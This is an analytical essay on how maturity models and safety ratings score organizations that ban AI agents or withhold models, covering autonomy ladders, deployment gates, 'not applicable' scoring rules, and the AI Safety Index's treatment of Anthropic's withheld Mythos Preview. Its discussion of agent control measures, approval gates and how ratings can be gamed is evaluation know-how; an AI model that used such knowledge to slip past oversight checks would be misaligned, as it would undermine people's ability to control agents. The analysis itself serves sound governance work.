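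The hospital's level in Acharya's model depends on whether the assessor looks at outcomes or activities. The hospital should match or beat the top level on outcomes, such as sprawl and incidents caused by its own agents, but it has little to show for activities such as monitoring what agents delegate to each other. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, read both Acharya's model and Microsoft's as measures of whether governance activities exist and how widely an organization has adopted them. On that reading, the hospital scores low in every domain that presupposes agents, unless the assessor adds a rule for domains that don't apply. Acharya's summary of the model doesn't include such a rule.

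### Ladders of control, and conditions for deployment

Security specialists tend to order maturity levels by control. *AgentStripes* (2026), a survey of maturity models for agents, puts security models in a separate class from models of organizational readiness. One security model, AI-ZTMM, takes its four levels from the Zero Trust Maturity Model of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (Under "zero trust," no person or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network.) AI-ZTMM assesses how well an organization controls the agents it runs, so a company should not drop a level for taking permissions away from its agents. The hospital runs no agents, so it should have no level rather than the lowest one. Experts have reviewed AI-ZTMM and its makers have compared it with documented attacks, but no organization has used it yet.

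Telukunta and colleagues also grade control, at four scales: the single agent, groups of agents that interact, teams of people and agents, and the whole automated fleet. They treat autonomy as something an organization should raise or lower according to results. Software engineers already work with an "error budget," the amount of failure they will tolerate over a given period. Telukunta and colleagues extend this to the quality of an agent's decisions and tie the agent's autonomy to how much of the budget is left. A company that puts its agents back under human approval after a bad month is following this framework, but it would move down a level on Forvis Mazars' ladder.

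The overall index gives most of the weight to the weakest of the four scales, on the reasoning that strong controls at one scale can't make up for neglect at another. This is sensible for a company that has agents at every scale, but it could badly penalize one that doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the weakest scale counts for 60% and the average of all four for 40%. A company runs a single agent, controls it perfectly and has no groups of agents. If the rater records a zero for groups, the company gets 0% for its weakest scale and 75% for the average, which comes to 30% overall. If the rater leaves groups out, the company gets 100%. Under the first rule, the company could improve its safety grade most quickly by deploying a second agent and letting the two interact.

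Ranking agents by autonomy does no harm if nobody treats the highest level as the best. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts agents into five levels, A1 to A5, by what an organization authorizes them to do, not by what they are technically able to do. Control comes from supervising the running agent at A3, from rules set in advance at A4, and from delegated authority at A5. A4 and A5 need much stronger justification and safeguards, and the paper predicts that most real uses will stay at A1 to A3. So an organization at A2 isn't behind one at A5, and it has less to justify.

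Other schemes require control before deployment. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a ladder of autonomy, but it lets agents only observe and propose, not act, until the organization has five verified safeguards in place. These include a catalog of signed policies and a checkpoint on every route by which an agent could act. To close this first phase, an assessor confirms that the organization's systems show no actions by agents and no actions of unproven origin. The hospital could pass that check today, since the same check tests fairly well whether a ban is working. It could also build all five safeguards and stop there, though it would remain at the bottom of the autonomy ladder.

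Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, propose a similar condition for releasing AI models. Their gate is either 0 or 1, and a breach of any critical safety requirement stops the release regardless of the model's other scores. They describe strategy as "the exercise of intentional restraint." A developer that cancels a launch at this gate has followed the procedure correctly, but it fails to advance on a maturity model that measures adoption.

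The difference between these designs is easy to write down. Let *a* be the autonomy that an organization allows its agents, *c* the level of control it has achieved, and *r*(*a*) the minimum control that autonomy *a* requires. A ladder of adoption reports *a*, and a ladder of control reports *c*. A condition for deployment asks whether

*c* ≥ *r*(*a*).

More autonomy requires more control, so *r* rises with *a*. If an organization switches off an agent and keeps its safeguards, *a* falls and *c* stays the same. The requirement *r*(*a*) falls or stays the same, so an organization that met the condition still meets it. One that failed may now pass, which is the right result if it switched off the agent it couldn't control. The hospital's *a* is zero, but *r*(0) is above zero because the hospital still has to enforce its ban and deal with agents in suppliers' software.

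### The case for measuring adoption

Adoption models still have uses. A health ministry that wants to know how many hospitals use agents needs a measure that gives a low value to those that don't. A company that has already decided to deploy agents can use Microsoft's five separate levels to check whether its safeguards are keeping up with its technology. Microsoft advises increasing autonomy only where processes are well defined and governance is mature, which is close to the condition above.

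Waiting can also be a mistake. If agents could safely sort the hospital's referral letters, the ban makes patients wait longer. Staff may turn to unapproved tools, and Microsoft warns that treating low-risk personal agents as strictly as critical ones encourages this "shadow AI." Microsoft has a commercial interest here because it sells the tools that hospitals would approve, but the warning is plausible. A hospital that never runs a pilot also gets no practice supervising agents.

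These reasons justify publishing an adoption level but not treating it as a safety grade, especially as control seems to lag well behind use. Acharya cites industry surveys in which only 21% of enterprises have mature governance for autonomous agents. Telukunta and colleagues used public evidence to score 35 public deployments on their own scale and placed every one in the lowest band. Some of those companies may have better controls than outsiders can see. Even so, a buyer who learns only that a supplier uses agents heavily has little reason to infer that it controls them well.

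### The switch-off test

A rater can check whether a maturity model rewards adoption by asking whether an organization's level would fall if it switched off a risky capability but kept all its safeguards. If so, the level at least partly measures adoption, and the rater shouldn't present it as a safety grade.

| Model | What a high level describes | Would switching off agents lower the level? |
|---|---|---|
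| Microsoft | An "agent-first enterprise" | Yes, in most pillars |
| *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* | Autonomous agents under a central orchestrator | Yes |
| Forvis Mazars | "Full Autonomy" | Yes |
| Acharya | Strong governance in 12 domains | Yes if the assessor counts activities, no if the assessor counts outcomes |
| AI-ZTMM, as *AgentStripes* describes it | Tight control over the agents in use | No, though with the last agent gone there is nothing to grade |
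| Telukunta and colleagues | Strong control at all four scales | Only if the rater scores an empty scale as zero |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Delegated authority | Yes, but a higher level is not a better grade |

The words "kept all its safeguards" matter. If a bank switches off an AI system that detects fraud, its customers lose some protection, and a lower safety grade is fair. A lower grade is also fair for a company that shuts down its agents in a panic and stops keeping records of what they did.

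The rater should also test smaller changes, such as requiring approval for an agent that used to act alone. A rater might have a sound rule for the hospital, which has no agents, and still mark down the invoice company for making its agents ask a clerk. The rater can also test the reverse case, where an organization adds an agent but no safeguards. If the level rises, the organization can improve its grade by taking on risk.

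A rater who wants a safety grade from an existing adoption model can apply the test line by line. Under the heading of responsible AI, Microsoft's Level 400 for organization and culture expects leaders to "consistently model AI-first behaviors" and to make responsible decisions about AI. The hospital director's ban on agents fails the first requirement but may meet the second. The rater can keep the second requirement in the safety grade and move the first to a separate measure of adoption.

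## Choosing a score for items that do not apply

After a rater moves the adoption requirements into a separate measure, some of the remaining items still apply only to organizations that use agents. One such item might be whether a person approves each payment an agent makes. The hospital that bans agents has nothing to enter for that item. The rater can score it as zero, exclude it or count it as met. Existing schemes for software security and for defense suppliers treat such items in opposite ways.

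### Zero for an activity the organization decides to skip

OWASP SAMM (2023) argues for giving a zero to items that do not apply. The project maintains a maturity model for software security, in which an organization scores itself from 0 to 3 on each of several "practices," such as designing secure systems. When users asked what to do about activities they thought didn't apply to them, the project's core team answered that an activity is very rarely inapplicable and discussed two situations in which people wrongly think it is.

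An activity can still apply when another team or a supplier is responsible for it. For example, if only a company's central security team may write policies, a business unit will have none of its own, but its assessors should still score whatever the central team provides. Similarly, a hospital may have no say in who approves the actions of agents in a supplier's software, but those agents still act on its records, so the rater should score the supplier's controls instead of recording "not applicable."

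In other cases the organization could perform the activity but decides against it. OWASP SAMM's example is an organization whose culture favors letting software teams choose their own tools, so it won't impose a list of approved technologies. The core team accepts this as a valid decision, but tells the organization to record 0.0 for the activity, now and in all future targets.

| Activity in the Security Architecture practice | Score now | Target |
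|---|---|---|
| Train teams in basic principles of secure design | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Identify the technologies in use and their risks | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Establish common design patterns | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Standardize technologies across applications | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Use reference architectures and keep evaluating them | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Impose standard technologies on all development | 0.00 (refused) | 0.00 (refused) |
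| **Score for the practice** | **0.50** | **2.00** |

The practice score is half the sum of the six activity scores. An organization that refuses one activity can therefore score at most 2.50 out of 3.00.

OWASP SAMM defends scoring these items as zero because organizations compare their scores in the project's benchmark, and the scores would not be comparable if each organization adjusted the formula to suit itself. The core team also thinks organizations are wrong to feel penalized, because the model has no passing score. A score of 1.39 is meaningful only when compared with last year's score, a target or another organization's result.

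Comparability is a good reason to apply one rule to every organization, but that rule doesn't have to give inapplicable activities a zero. If every organization in the benchmark counted them as met, their scores would still share the same scale from 0 to 3. The point about passing scores holds only while an organization uses the model for its own planning. If a buyer required 2.75 for this practice, that would become a passing score, and the organization in the example could never reach it.

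For managers who dislike the low number, the core team suggests reporting progress toward the target. An organization with a target of 2.00 that rises from 0.50 to 1.25 in a year can report 50%. This works well within one organization but is no use for ranking several, because each chooses its own target. A less ambitious organization that rises from 0.50 to its target of 0.75 can report 100%.

The core team also suggests reporting the score as a share of the highest score the organization can still reach, so that a score of 2.00 becomes 80% of 2.50 instead of 67% of 3.00. This amounts to excluding the refused activity, and it hides the refusal even though the activity does apply by the team's own reasoning. The article is a little inconsistent here, since its table labels the activity "N/A (0.00)" after the team has explained in the text why it isn't N/A.

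### Full points when there is nothing to secure

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, does the opposite with its suppliers. A supplier that handles sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* (32 CFR § 170.24), an assessor starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A supplier that had a security plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

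The assessor records each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and treats "not applicable" the same as "met." The regulation's example is a five-point requirement to keep publicly accessible systems separate from internal networks. A supplier with no such systems in the assessment's scope loses no points.

These points can decide who is eligible for a contract. Under the Department of Defense's (2024) certification program, a supplier must either meet all 110 requirements or score at least 80% (88 of 110 points) and fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. Only some gaps qualify for this extra time.

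Suppose a supplier forbids remote access, wireless connections and mobile devices on its network, and meets every requirement on other subjects. Five of the requirements about those three capabilities are worth five points each. If the assessor scored just these five as unmet, the supplier's score would fall from 110 points to 85, too low for even conditional approval. To recover all 25 points, the supplier would have to introduce all three capabilities and secure them, which would give attackers three more targets.

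The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020), an older set of scoring instructions, tells assessors not to subtract points for those five requirements if the supplier doesn't permit the capability. But the supplier should also have a policy and a procedure to keep anyone from enabling it by mistake. Department staff were to discuss this when they reviewed the supplier's security plan, and to deduct a point if the policy and procedure were missing. The results for wireless access are as follows.

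| State of the supplier's wireless access | Points lost |
|---|---|
| In use, with authorization, authentication and encryption | 0 |
| Not permitted, with a policy and procedure to keep it off | 0 |
| Not permitted, with no policy or procedure | 1 |
| In use, with none of those safeguards | 10 |

This order is sensible because careless use scores far below the rest, and a supplier that lacks wireless only because it never got around to adopting it scores slightly below full marks.

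The exemption is incomplete, though. The scoring template has no such note beside three other requirements that concern remote access and mobile devices. Two of them, routing remote sessions through managed access points and authorizing privileged commands sent remotely, seem as pointless without remote access as the exempted ones. The third, encrypting sensitive data on mobile devices, may lack a note for a good reason, since a ban on connecting phones to the network doesn't stop an employee from copying files to a laptop and taking it home. A rater who writes exemptions item by item is likely to overlook some. The current regulation avoids this problem with a general rule that lets an assessor find any requirement inapplicable.

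New contracts no longer appear to use the 2020 methodology. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* introduced new purchasing rules on information security, effective February 1, 2026. According to Corp-InfoTech's *DFARS Assessment Changes Explained*, a vendor's guide for contractors, the new contract clause directs government assessors to the methodology in section 170.24. That section includes the general rule on inapplicable requirements but no deduction for a missing policy, so the useful one-point penalty seems to have disappeared. An assessor can presumably still ask a supplier how it knows its wireless access is off.

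On July 13, 2026, the department also suspended the phase of the program that would have required outside assessments of suppliers starting in November (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). Suppliers still have to score themselves and post the result, and a senior official must affirm compliance every year. More changes are likely, since Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program. For now, many suppliers decide for themselves which requirements don't apply to them, and an outsider is less likely than before to check.

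### Refusing a safeguard and refusing a hazard

The OWASP SAMM and defense department rules conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of refusal. The organization that won't impose approved technologies is refusing a safeguard, and the risk remains because its teams still write software with whatever tools they like. The supplier without wireless access is refusing the hazard itself, since it has no wireless network for an attacker to break into.

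An item doesn't apply if the harm it guards against couldn't happen by the route the item covers. If the harm could still happen that way, the organization has refused a safeguard, and the rater should record "not met."

| Item | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves agents' payments | Agents pay invoices and nobody approves them | No agent can make or alter a payment |
| Wireless access requires authentication and encryption | Anyone in the parking lot can connect | There is no wireless access |
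| An agent's code runs in an isolated environment | The agent runs code directly on the company's servers | The agent cannot run code |
| Public systems are separate from internal ones | The public website shares a network with personnel files | There are no public systems |

By this test, zero is the right score for OWASP SAMM's own example but would be wrong for the hospital's missing payment approvals. The core team concedes that an activity can "strictly speaking" be inapplicable, but doesn't discuss organizations that have removed the hazard, probably because such cases are rare in its field. An organization that assesses its software security presumably produces software and so faces most of the hazards, whereas an organization can operate without any agents.

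An item that is worded too narrowly can stop applying while the risk remains. Suppose a company replaces its payment agent with an ordinary script that pays every invoice overnight. An item about "AI agents' payments" no longer applies, yet money still leaves the company without anyone's approval. The rater would do better to ask whether a person approves automated payments, whatever software makes them. An item can also apply to indirect ways of moving money. An agent that can't send money but can edit suppliers' bank details can still divert a payment, so the approval item should apply to it.

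The defense rules don't follow the distinction everywhere. An assessor also counts a requirement as met when the supplier has an "enduring exception," such as specialized manufacturing equipment that can't meet the requirement, and has described the exception and any mitigations in its security plan. The supplier then gets full points without the safeguard, even though the hazard remains. This may be reasonable for a factory that can't replace its machines. But under a similar rule in an AI rating, a company could say that its agents are too fast for human approval and still get the points. The rater should record such an item as "not met" and credit whatever the company does instead under a separate item.

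### Absent, unassessed and not applicable

The same question comes up in ratings of individual agents, because an agent that can't spend money doesn't need an approval step for payments. *AgentStripes* surveys other maturity models and presents its own, published in October 2026. This model rates a single released version of an agent, not the organization that uses it, so a hospital with no agents gets no rating. But the paper works out how to treat missing answers in unusual detail, and measures how some of the alternatives change the results.

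The model covers 40 capabilities, most of them safeguards, such as a limit on how long the agent can run. Language models act as judges and rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The score is a weighted average:

*S* = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ / 3) × *e*ᵢ.

Here *r*ᵢ is the judges' rating of capability *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. The factor *e*ᵢ reflects the strength of the evidence. It ranges from 0.50 for a description in the documentation to 1.00 for tests by the assessor or an independent party, with code at 0.70. A safeguard rated 2 on the evidence of its code therefore earns (2 / 3) × 0.70, or about 0.47 of the available credit.

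Every 12.5 points earn the agent one "stripe," up to seven. Gates can then limit it to fewer stripes. For example, an agent rated below 2 for controlling its consequential actions (those with effects in the real world) gets at most one stripe.

AgentStripes distinguishes three reasons why a capability may have no positive rating.

| State | Meaning | Effect on the score | Effect on a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
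| Absent | Evidence shows that the safeguard is missing | Counts as zero | The agent fails |
| Unassessed | The judges lacked evidence, or fewer than two gave a usable rating | The score appears as a range, with the capability left out at the upper end and counted as zero at the lower | The level appears as a range, and the lower end is the headline result |
| Not applicable | The capability has no bearing on this agent | Left out | Left out |

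In the developers' worked example, one unassessed capability of low importance makes the score a range from 48.24 to 51.25. Before any gates are applied, the upper figure is enough for four stripes and the lower for only three.

The distinction between "absent" and "unassessed" mattered a great deal in practice. The developers applied the model to 30 public code repositories containing agents, which required 1,200 ratings. The judges found 48 safeguards absent, left 225 capabilities unassessed, and marked only 11 inapplicable, so unassessed ratings were almost five times as common as absent ones. The developers checked all 22 unassessed cases among the capabilities that can trigger a gate and found that the repository always contained the relevant file or passage, but the judges hadn't received it. A rater who scored those cases as zero would have penalized the agents for gaps in the rater's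 own search.

Version 1.1.0 of the method, which the developers used in this trial, required judges to give a rating of 2 if nothing in the agent could violate the property in question. An agent that couldn't take any consequential action was therefore rated "adequate" at controlling such actions and passed that part of the safety gate, which is close to counting the item as met. The developers decided this was a mistake, because the level is meant to report safeguards that an agent has been shown to have. Version 1.2.0 records the item as not applicable.

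When the developers re-scored the 30 repositories with this one change, only one level changed. A software framework for building agents went from one stripe to two, because its only shortfall on the safety gate was in controlling consequential actions. The developers also tried assuming that every agent would have read-only access, so the safety gate no longer included control of consequential actions or isolation of generated code. Ten levels changed, all from one stripe to two.

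The results in this sample depended heavily on what the agents were assumed to be used for, and hardly at all on the choice between "adequate" and "not applicable". If a developer can obtain the read-only treatment just by declaring it, it can easily get a better level. The rater should therefore check the permissions the agent actually has, because an agent that can delete files is still a hazard even if the developer intends to use it only for reading.

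These counts come from a narrow test. None of the 30 repositories could get more than two stripes because the developers hadn't collected evidence from actual runs, so the levels had little room to change. The developers set the weights and gates by their own judgment, revised the rules after seeing the first results, and have no evidence that agents with more stripes cause fewer incidents. They also advise against using the levels for public rankings. The three states are still worth copying because they are useful whether or not the weights are right.

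### When exclusion lowers a score

Excluding questions that don't apply to an organization can lower the score of a company that withdraws a risky capability, even though this looks neutral.

Let the general items have a total weight of *G* and an average score of *g*, and let the agent items have a total weight of *H* and an average score of *h*. While the company uses agents, its overall score is

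(*Gg* + *Hh*) / (*G* + *H*).

If the company switches its agents off and the rater excludes the agent items, the score is simply *g*. The difference between the new score and the old one is

*H*(*g* − *h*) / (*G* + *H*).

This is positive only if *g* is greater than *h*, so exclusion raises the score only if the excluded items had a lower average than the rest.

Suppose a company meets six of ten general items and nine of ten agent items, for a score of 15 out of 20, or 75%. It then switches off its agents for safety reasons and changes nothing else. Its new score depends heavily on which of the three rules is used.

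| Treatment of the agent items | Change in the score | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each | −*Hh* / (*G* + *H*) | 75% falls to 30% |
| Exclusion | *H*(*g* − *h*) / (*G* + *H*) | 75% falls to 60% |
| Counting as met | *H*(1 − *h*) / (*G* + *H*) | 75% rises to 80% |

Before the withdrawal, the company lacked five safeguards that it needed, four general ones and one for its agents. The withdrawal reduces the gaps to four and removes a source of risk, but under exclusion it also lowers the company's score by 15 points. If a buyer requires 70%, the company loses that customer because it became more cautious.

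A defender of exclusion could fairly reply that the lower score accurately describes the safeguards the company still needs. Their average quality has fallen because the company was good at controlling agents and is mediocre at everything else. But buyers are likely to read a safety score as a measure of risk, and the risk from agents has fallen. The company can also regain its 15 points by switching the agents back on, without fixing any of its four general weaknesses.

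How often excluding the agent items penalizes a company for withdrawing its agents depends on which safeguards companies neglect. Control of agents seems to lag behind their use, so most companies that run agents probably do worse on the agent items than on the general ones, and their scores would rise if they withdrew their agents. The penalty falls on companies that control their agents unusually well, whose judgment about when to switch an agent off is probably also the most valuable.

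Counting the agent items only when they raise the score would hide a company's failures on them. AgentStripes has a rule of this kind for nine "emerging" capabilities, which its developers thought were not yet common practice. It adds such a capability only if its credit is above the weighted average of the capabilities already counted. This is a lenient way to treat new practices, but it works badly for dangerous ones. If a company met six of ten general items and one of ten agent items, the rule would add the one success and ignore the nine failures, for a score of 7 out of 11, or 64%. The same company would score 60% if it had no agents. The developers noticed a similar problem in AgentStripes, where an agent that lacked an important safeguard, such as limits on its access to data, couldn't lose points for it. Version 1.2.0 counts the most important emerging capabilities normally.

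Counting inapplicable items as met never lowers the score of a company that withdraws, because *h* can't exceed 1. But it can hide poor general safeguards. A company that meets none of the ten general items, such as training staff and keeping a log of incidents, gets 50% because it has no agents. If the rater expands the agent list to 30 items, the same company gets 75%.

The defense department mostly avoids this weakness because a supplier must eventually meet every requirement that applies to it, so one unmet general requirement blocks final approval, however many others are inapplicable. When passing requires meeting every applicable item, excluding the inapplicable items and counting them as met lead to the same decision. The two methods give different results when a rater publishes a graded score or accepts a partial one, as most raters of AI companies do.

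### False claims that an item does not apply

One important advantage of the zero rule is that an organization gains nothing by lying about which items apply. Organization B from the earlier example meets eight of ten general items but only four of ten agent items, so it scores 60%. If B falsely tells the rater that it has no agents, its score falls to 40% under the zero rule, but rises to 80% under exclusion and to 90% if the rater counts inapplicable items as met.

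B can score even higher under exclusion by declaring items inapplicable one by one. It can admit to having agents, keep the four agent items it meets and declare the other six inapplicable. It then scores 12 of 14, or 86%, more than if it had denied having agents altogether. To prevent this, the rater should decide applicability once for each capability and use that decision for all the related items. If B's agents can make payments, every item about agents' payments applies.

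Suppliers have a similar incentive under the defense scores, because one with 83 points can reach the minimum of 88 by marking a single five-point requirement as inapplicable.

The usual protection is to make the organization prove its claim with the kinds of evidence described for abstention, such as a dated decision and a live test of the block. For a single agent, the rater can inspect its tools and permissions. Both methods require positive evidence that the capability is off. An empty list of agents is weak evidence, because a company that doesn't track its agents may also have one.

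The rater can also have someone outside the organization decide whether an item applies. For example, a defense supplier can ask the department's chief information officer to rule that a requirement doesn't apply, and an assessor will consider the ruling only if it is in the supplier's security plan. This keeps suppliers from being the only judges of their own claims, but it would be slow for a rater with hundreds of companies and dozens of conditional items. It makes most sense for the few items that can trigger a gate, because a false claim does the most damage there.

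Another option is to publish how thoroughly somebody has checked the score. Under the 2020 methodology, the Department of Defense assigned "low" confidence to a supplier's self-assessment, "medium" if department staff had reviewed the security plan, and "high" if they had examined the evidence and verified the safeguards. An AI rating could attach one of these labels to each finding of "not applicable." A buyer could then accept an unchecked claim about a minor item but require an inspection for an important one.

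Legal penalties also help where they exist. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification to the government can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and employees who report it can share in the money. Fuentes and colleagues mention two recent settlements over cybersecurity scores, $4.6 million for inflated scores and $875,000 for missing controls and false scores. These cases confirm that some suppliers misreport, but not that they did so by claiming that requirements were inapplicable. The organizer of a voluntary AI rating has no comparable penalty, but it can withdraw a grade and publish the reason, and a buyer can write the supplier's answers into the contract.

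Penalties also do little about honest mistakes. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that outside assessors had been finding export-control violations that suppliers didn't know about. Similarly, a hospital could sincerely report that it has no AI agents and be wrong if a software update had added one the month before.

But inspections are expensive. The department estimates that one outside assessment costs about $105,000, and complaints about the burden on small businesses led to the suspension. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the suspension, although the respondents were contractors who would have had to pay. Checking an abstention should usually cost less than a full assessment, because a rater who confirms that no agent can run on a network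 has dealt with all ten agent items at once, whereas a company with agents needs a separate check of each safeguard.

When a rater can't do even that, it can treat the claim as unassessed and publish a range. If B claims without verification that it has no agents, its range would be 40% to 80%, with the agent items counted as zero at the lower end and excluded at the upper. If the rater uses the lower end as the headline score, as AgentStripes does for its gates, B loses 20 points by lying. An honest abstainer with the same general safeguards would get the same range at first, but it could reach 80% by letting the rater try to install an agent.

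## How safety ratings of AI companies treat a withheld model

OWASP SAMM and the US Department of Defense both have a written rule for items that do not apply. The AI Safety Index has none, so only a real case can show how its reviewers treat abstention. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the July 2026 edition up to June 3. By then Anthropic had been withholding Mythos Preview, its strongest model, from the general public for eight weeks. Anthropic still ranked first of the nine companies, so withholding the model did not keep it from first place, though it may still have raised or lowered its score.

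### Who gets a grade, and how

The institute's staff fill in a grading sheet for each of the 37 indicators, with the facts about all nine companies side by side. Each of the seven reviewers then gives every company a letter grade in each domain the reviewer knows well. Reviewers can weigh the indicators within a domain however they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If a company has no product for an indicator to measure, each reviewer decides privately how much that affects the grade.

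Some developers are not rated at all. The institute chose companies by checking Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on April 11, 2026, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

A developer that stopped releasing models would fall on the leaderboard in the same way. It might be graded in one more edition, as DeepSeek was, and then receive no grade. That is better than an F, but an investor who compares companies by their grades would have no basis for judging the developer.

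### Where withholding could change a grade

The table sorts the 37 indicators by what would happen if a developer kept its models from the public.

| Domain | Needs a model that outsiders can use | Withholding changes little | Withholding could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Bug bounties | The other five, on testing for dangerous abilities | None |
| Current harms (9) | Four collections of benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy | None | Protection against fine-tuning, safety incidents, military use |
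| Safety frameworks (4) | None | All four | None |
| Existential safety (4) | None | Internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers | Strategy for extreme risks |
| Governance and accountability (4) | None | All four | None |
| Information sharing (10) | Disclosure of system prompts | The other nine | None |
| **Total (37)** | **8** | **25** | **4** |

The sorting takes some judgment. The five testing indicators are in the middle column because a developer can test a model it never releases and publish the results, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the institute applies the main testing indicator to external deployments because, it says, companies reveal too little about internal ones. The strategy indicator is in the last column because it asks for clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and such criteria are more believable from a developer that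 has actually halted something.

Two thirds of the indicators concern documents, staff and research that a company can have whether or not it sells anything. A company that withholds a model is most likely to lose points in Current Harms, where six of the nine indicators need a model that outsiders can use. Even these don't always require public release. A developer can let a benchmark's makers test a withheld model in confidence, and Anthropic already runs its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, with invited researchers. The watermarking indicator, however, does not apply if no member of the public receives the model's output, because nobody needs help recognizing it.

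Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so a low grade in one has a limited effect. If Anthropic had never sold a model and the reviewers had given it an F for Current Harms instead of a B- (about 2.7 points), its overall score would have fallen by about 0.45, from 2.66 to 2.21. With everything else unchanged, it would have ranked second, just behind OpenAI at 2.28.

With an F, it would also have matched xAI's grade in that domain. The reviewers criticized xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The grading sheet cites an estimate of about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks. A developer with no public model would deserve a higher grade than xAI's.

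### How reviewers handle gaps in the evidence

The institute's written scale for Current Harms suggests that a reviewer would not give an F to a developer just because it has no public model to assess. An A means no meaningful safety failures, strong resistance to attack and negligible potential for harm, and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. A developer without a public model has had no public failures, which is closer to the description of an A. But it can't show that its model resists attack, so a strict reviewer could refuse to give it an A.

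The closest real example is Meta, which got a D- for Current Harms. The sheets have no results for its flagship model, Muse Spark, in any of the four collections of benchmarks. In their comments, however, the reviewers cite incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a court case over children's safety in which a jury found against Meta for $375 million. Those are ample reasons for a low grade, so Meta's D- is weak evidence of how the reviewers treat missing results.

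In the governance domain, the reviewers disagreed about missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate," while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. A low grade is easier to defend here than for a withheld model, because any company with employees can write a whistleblower policy, and these companies needed one and lacked it.

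One component of the index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group that averages six tests on its public dashboard. Lower scores are better. The grading sheet has no result for Alibaba on the test that measures how easily an attacker can misuse or manipulate an AI agent. Alibaba's average of 56.32 is exactly the mean of its other five results, so the calculation excludes the missing test.

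That probably made Alibaba look better than it should have. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored between 90 and 91 on the agent test, and a score of 90 would have moved Alibaba's average to about 62. Since the test does apply to Alibaba, reporting a range would have been more honest.

The institute treats silence about fine-tuning more generously. Fine-tuning is further training by a user, who can use it to remove a model's refusals. The index rates whether a company prevents this, and if a company publishes nothing about access to its frontier model, the institute assumes that the public has none. That is usually a safe guess, since a company that offers a fine-tuning service has to advertise it. But it also gives a company credit for an abstention it has neither declared nor proved.

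### What the reviewers did with Mythos Preview

The institute graded Anthropic's risk assessment and benchmark results on Claude Opus 4.7, which was on public sale. Of the eight companies with results, Anthropic had the best average in two of the four benchmark collections. A developer that withholds its newest model but keeps selling an older one is therefore well protected from the penalty, because reviewers can grade the older model, and only a developer with nothing on sale is exposed to it.

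Mythos Preview still appears in several sheets. The existential safety sheet describes Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, partly because it has the strongest model, Mythos. The military use sheet records that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview. On cybersecurity, the reviewers could read that Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training.

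The published comments on the six domains don't mention Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Some reviewers may have given credit for it in their confidential grades, but other developers would have no way to know.

In the institute's list of each company's progress, OpenAI's entry includes having "called for global governance institutions to slow development when needed." Anthropic's entry covers its safety framework, its testing and its openness about how its models should behave. The institute thus lists a call for restraint as progress but leaves out an actual case of it. These lists are brief and carry no points, so they are weak evidence of how the reviewers graded, but a company's managers will read them first.

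It is fair to count the existence of Mythos Preview against Anthropic, because building the model added to competitive pressure and using it internally carried risks that Anthropic itself described. A rating can do this and still credit the company for keeping the model from the public. The index counted the model against Anthropic but gave no visible credit for withholding it.

Hostility to restraint is an unlikely explanation. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. If anything, such a panel should favor a company that holds back.

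The index's evidence and grading method work against abstention, which outsiders seldom see. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. It can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume they are truthful. It also can't assess how well they protect their models from theft, which is one of the main remaining risks for a withheld model. The institute also admits that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

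OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra almost four months after the June cutoff, so the next edition will be the first that can reflect the decision.

### Weakened promises to pause

The reviewers commented far more on companies' promises. Four companies had pledged to stop or delay if their models became too dangerous, and all four had weakened that pledge by mid-2026. The institute's sheets show the changes in wording.

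| Company | Earlier promise | Promise in the July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of larger models, or delay deployment, whenever its safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | Halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards; it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
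| Google DeepMind | It "would" put deployment or development on hold, later softened to "may" | No commitment to a pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level, and do not release at the high level | Develop, or deploy, with mitigations |

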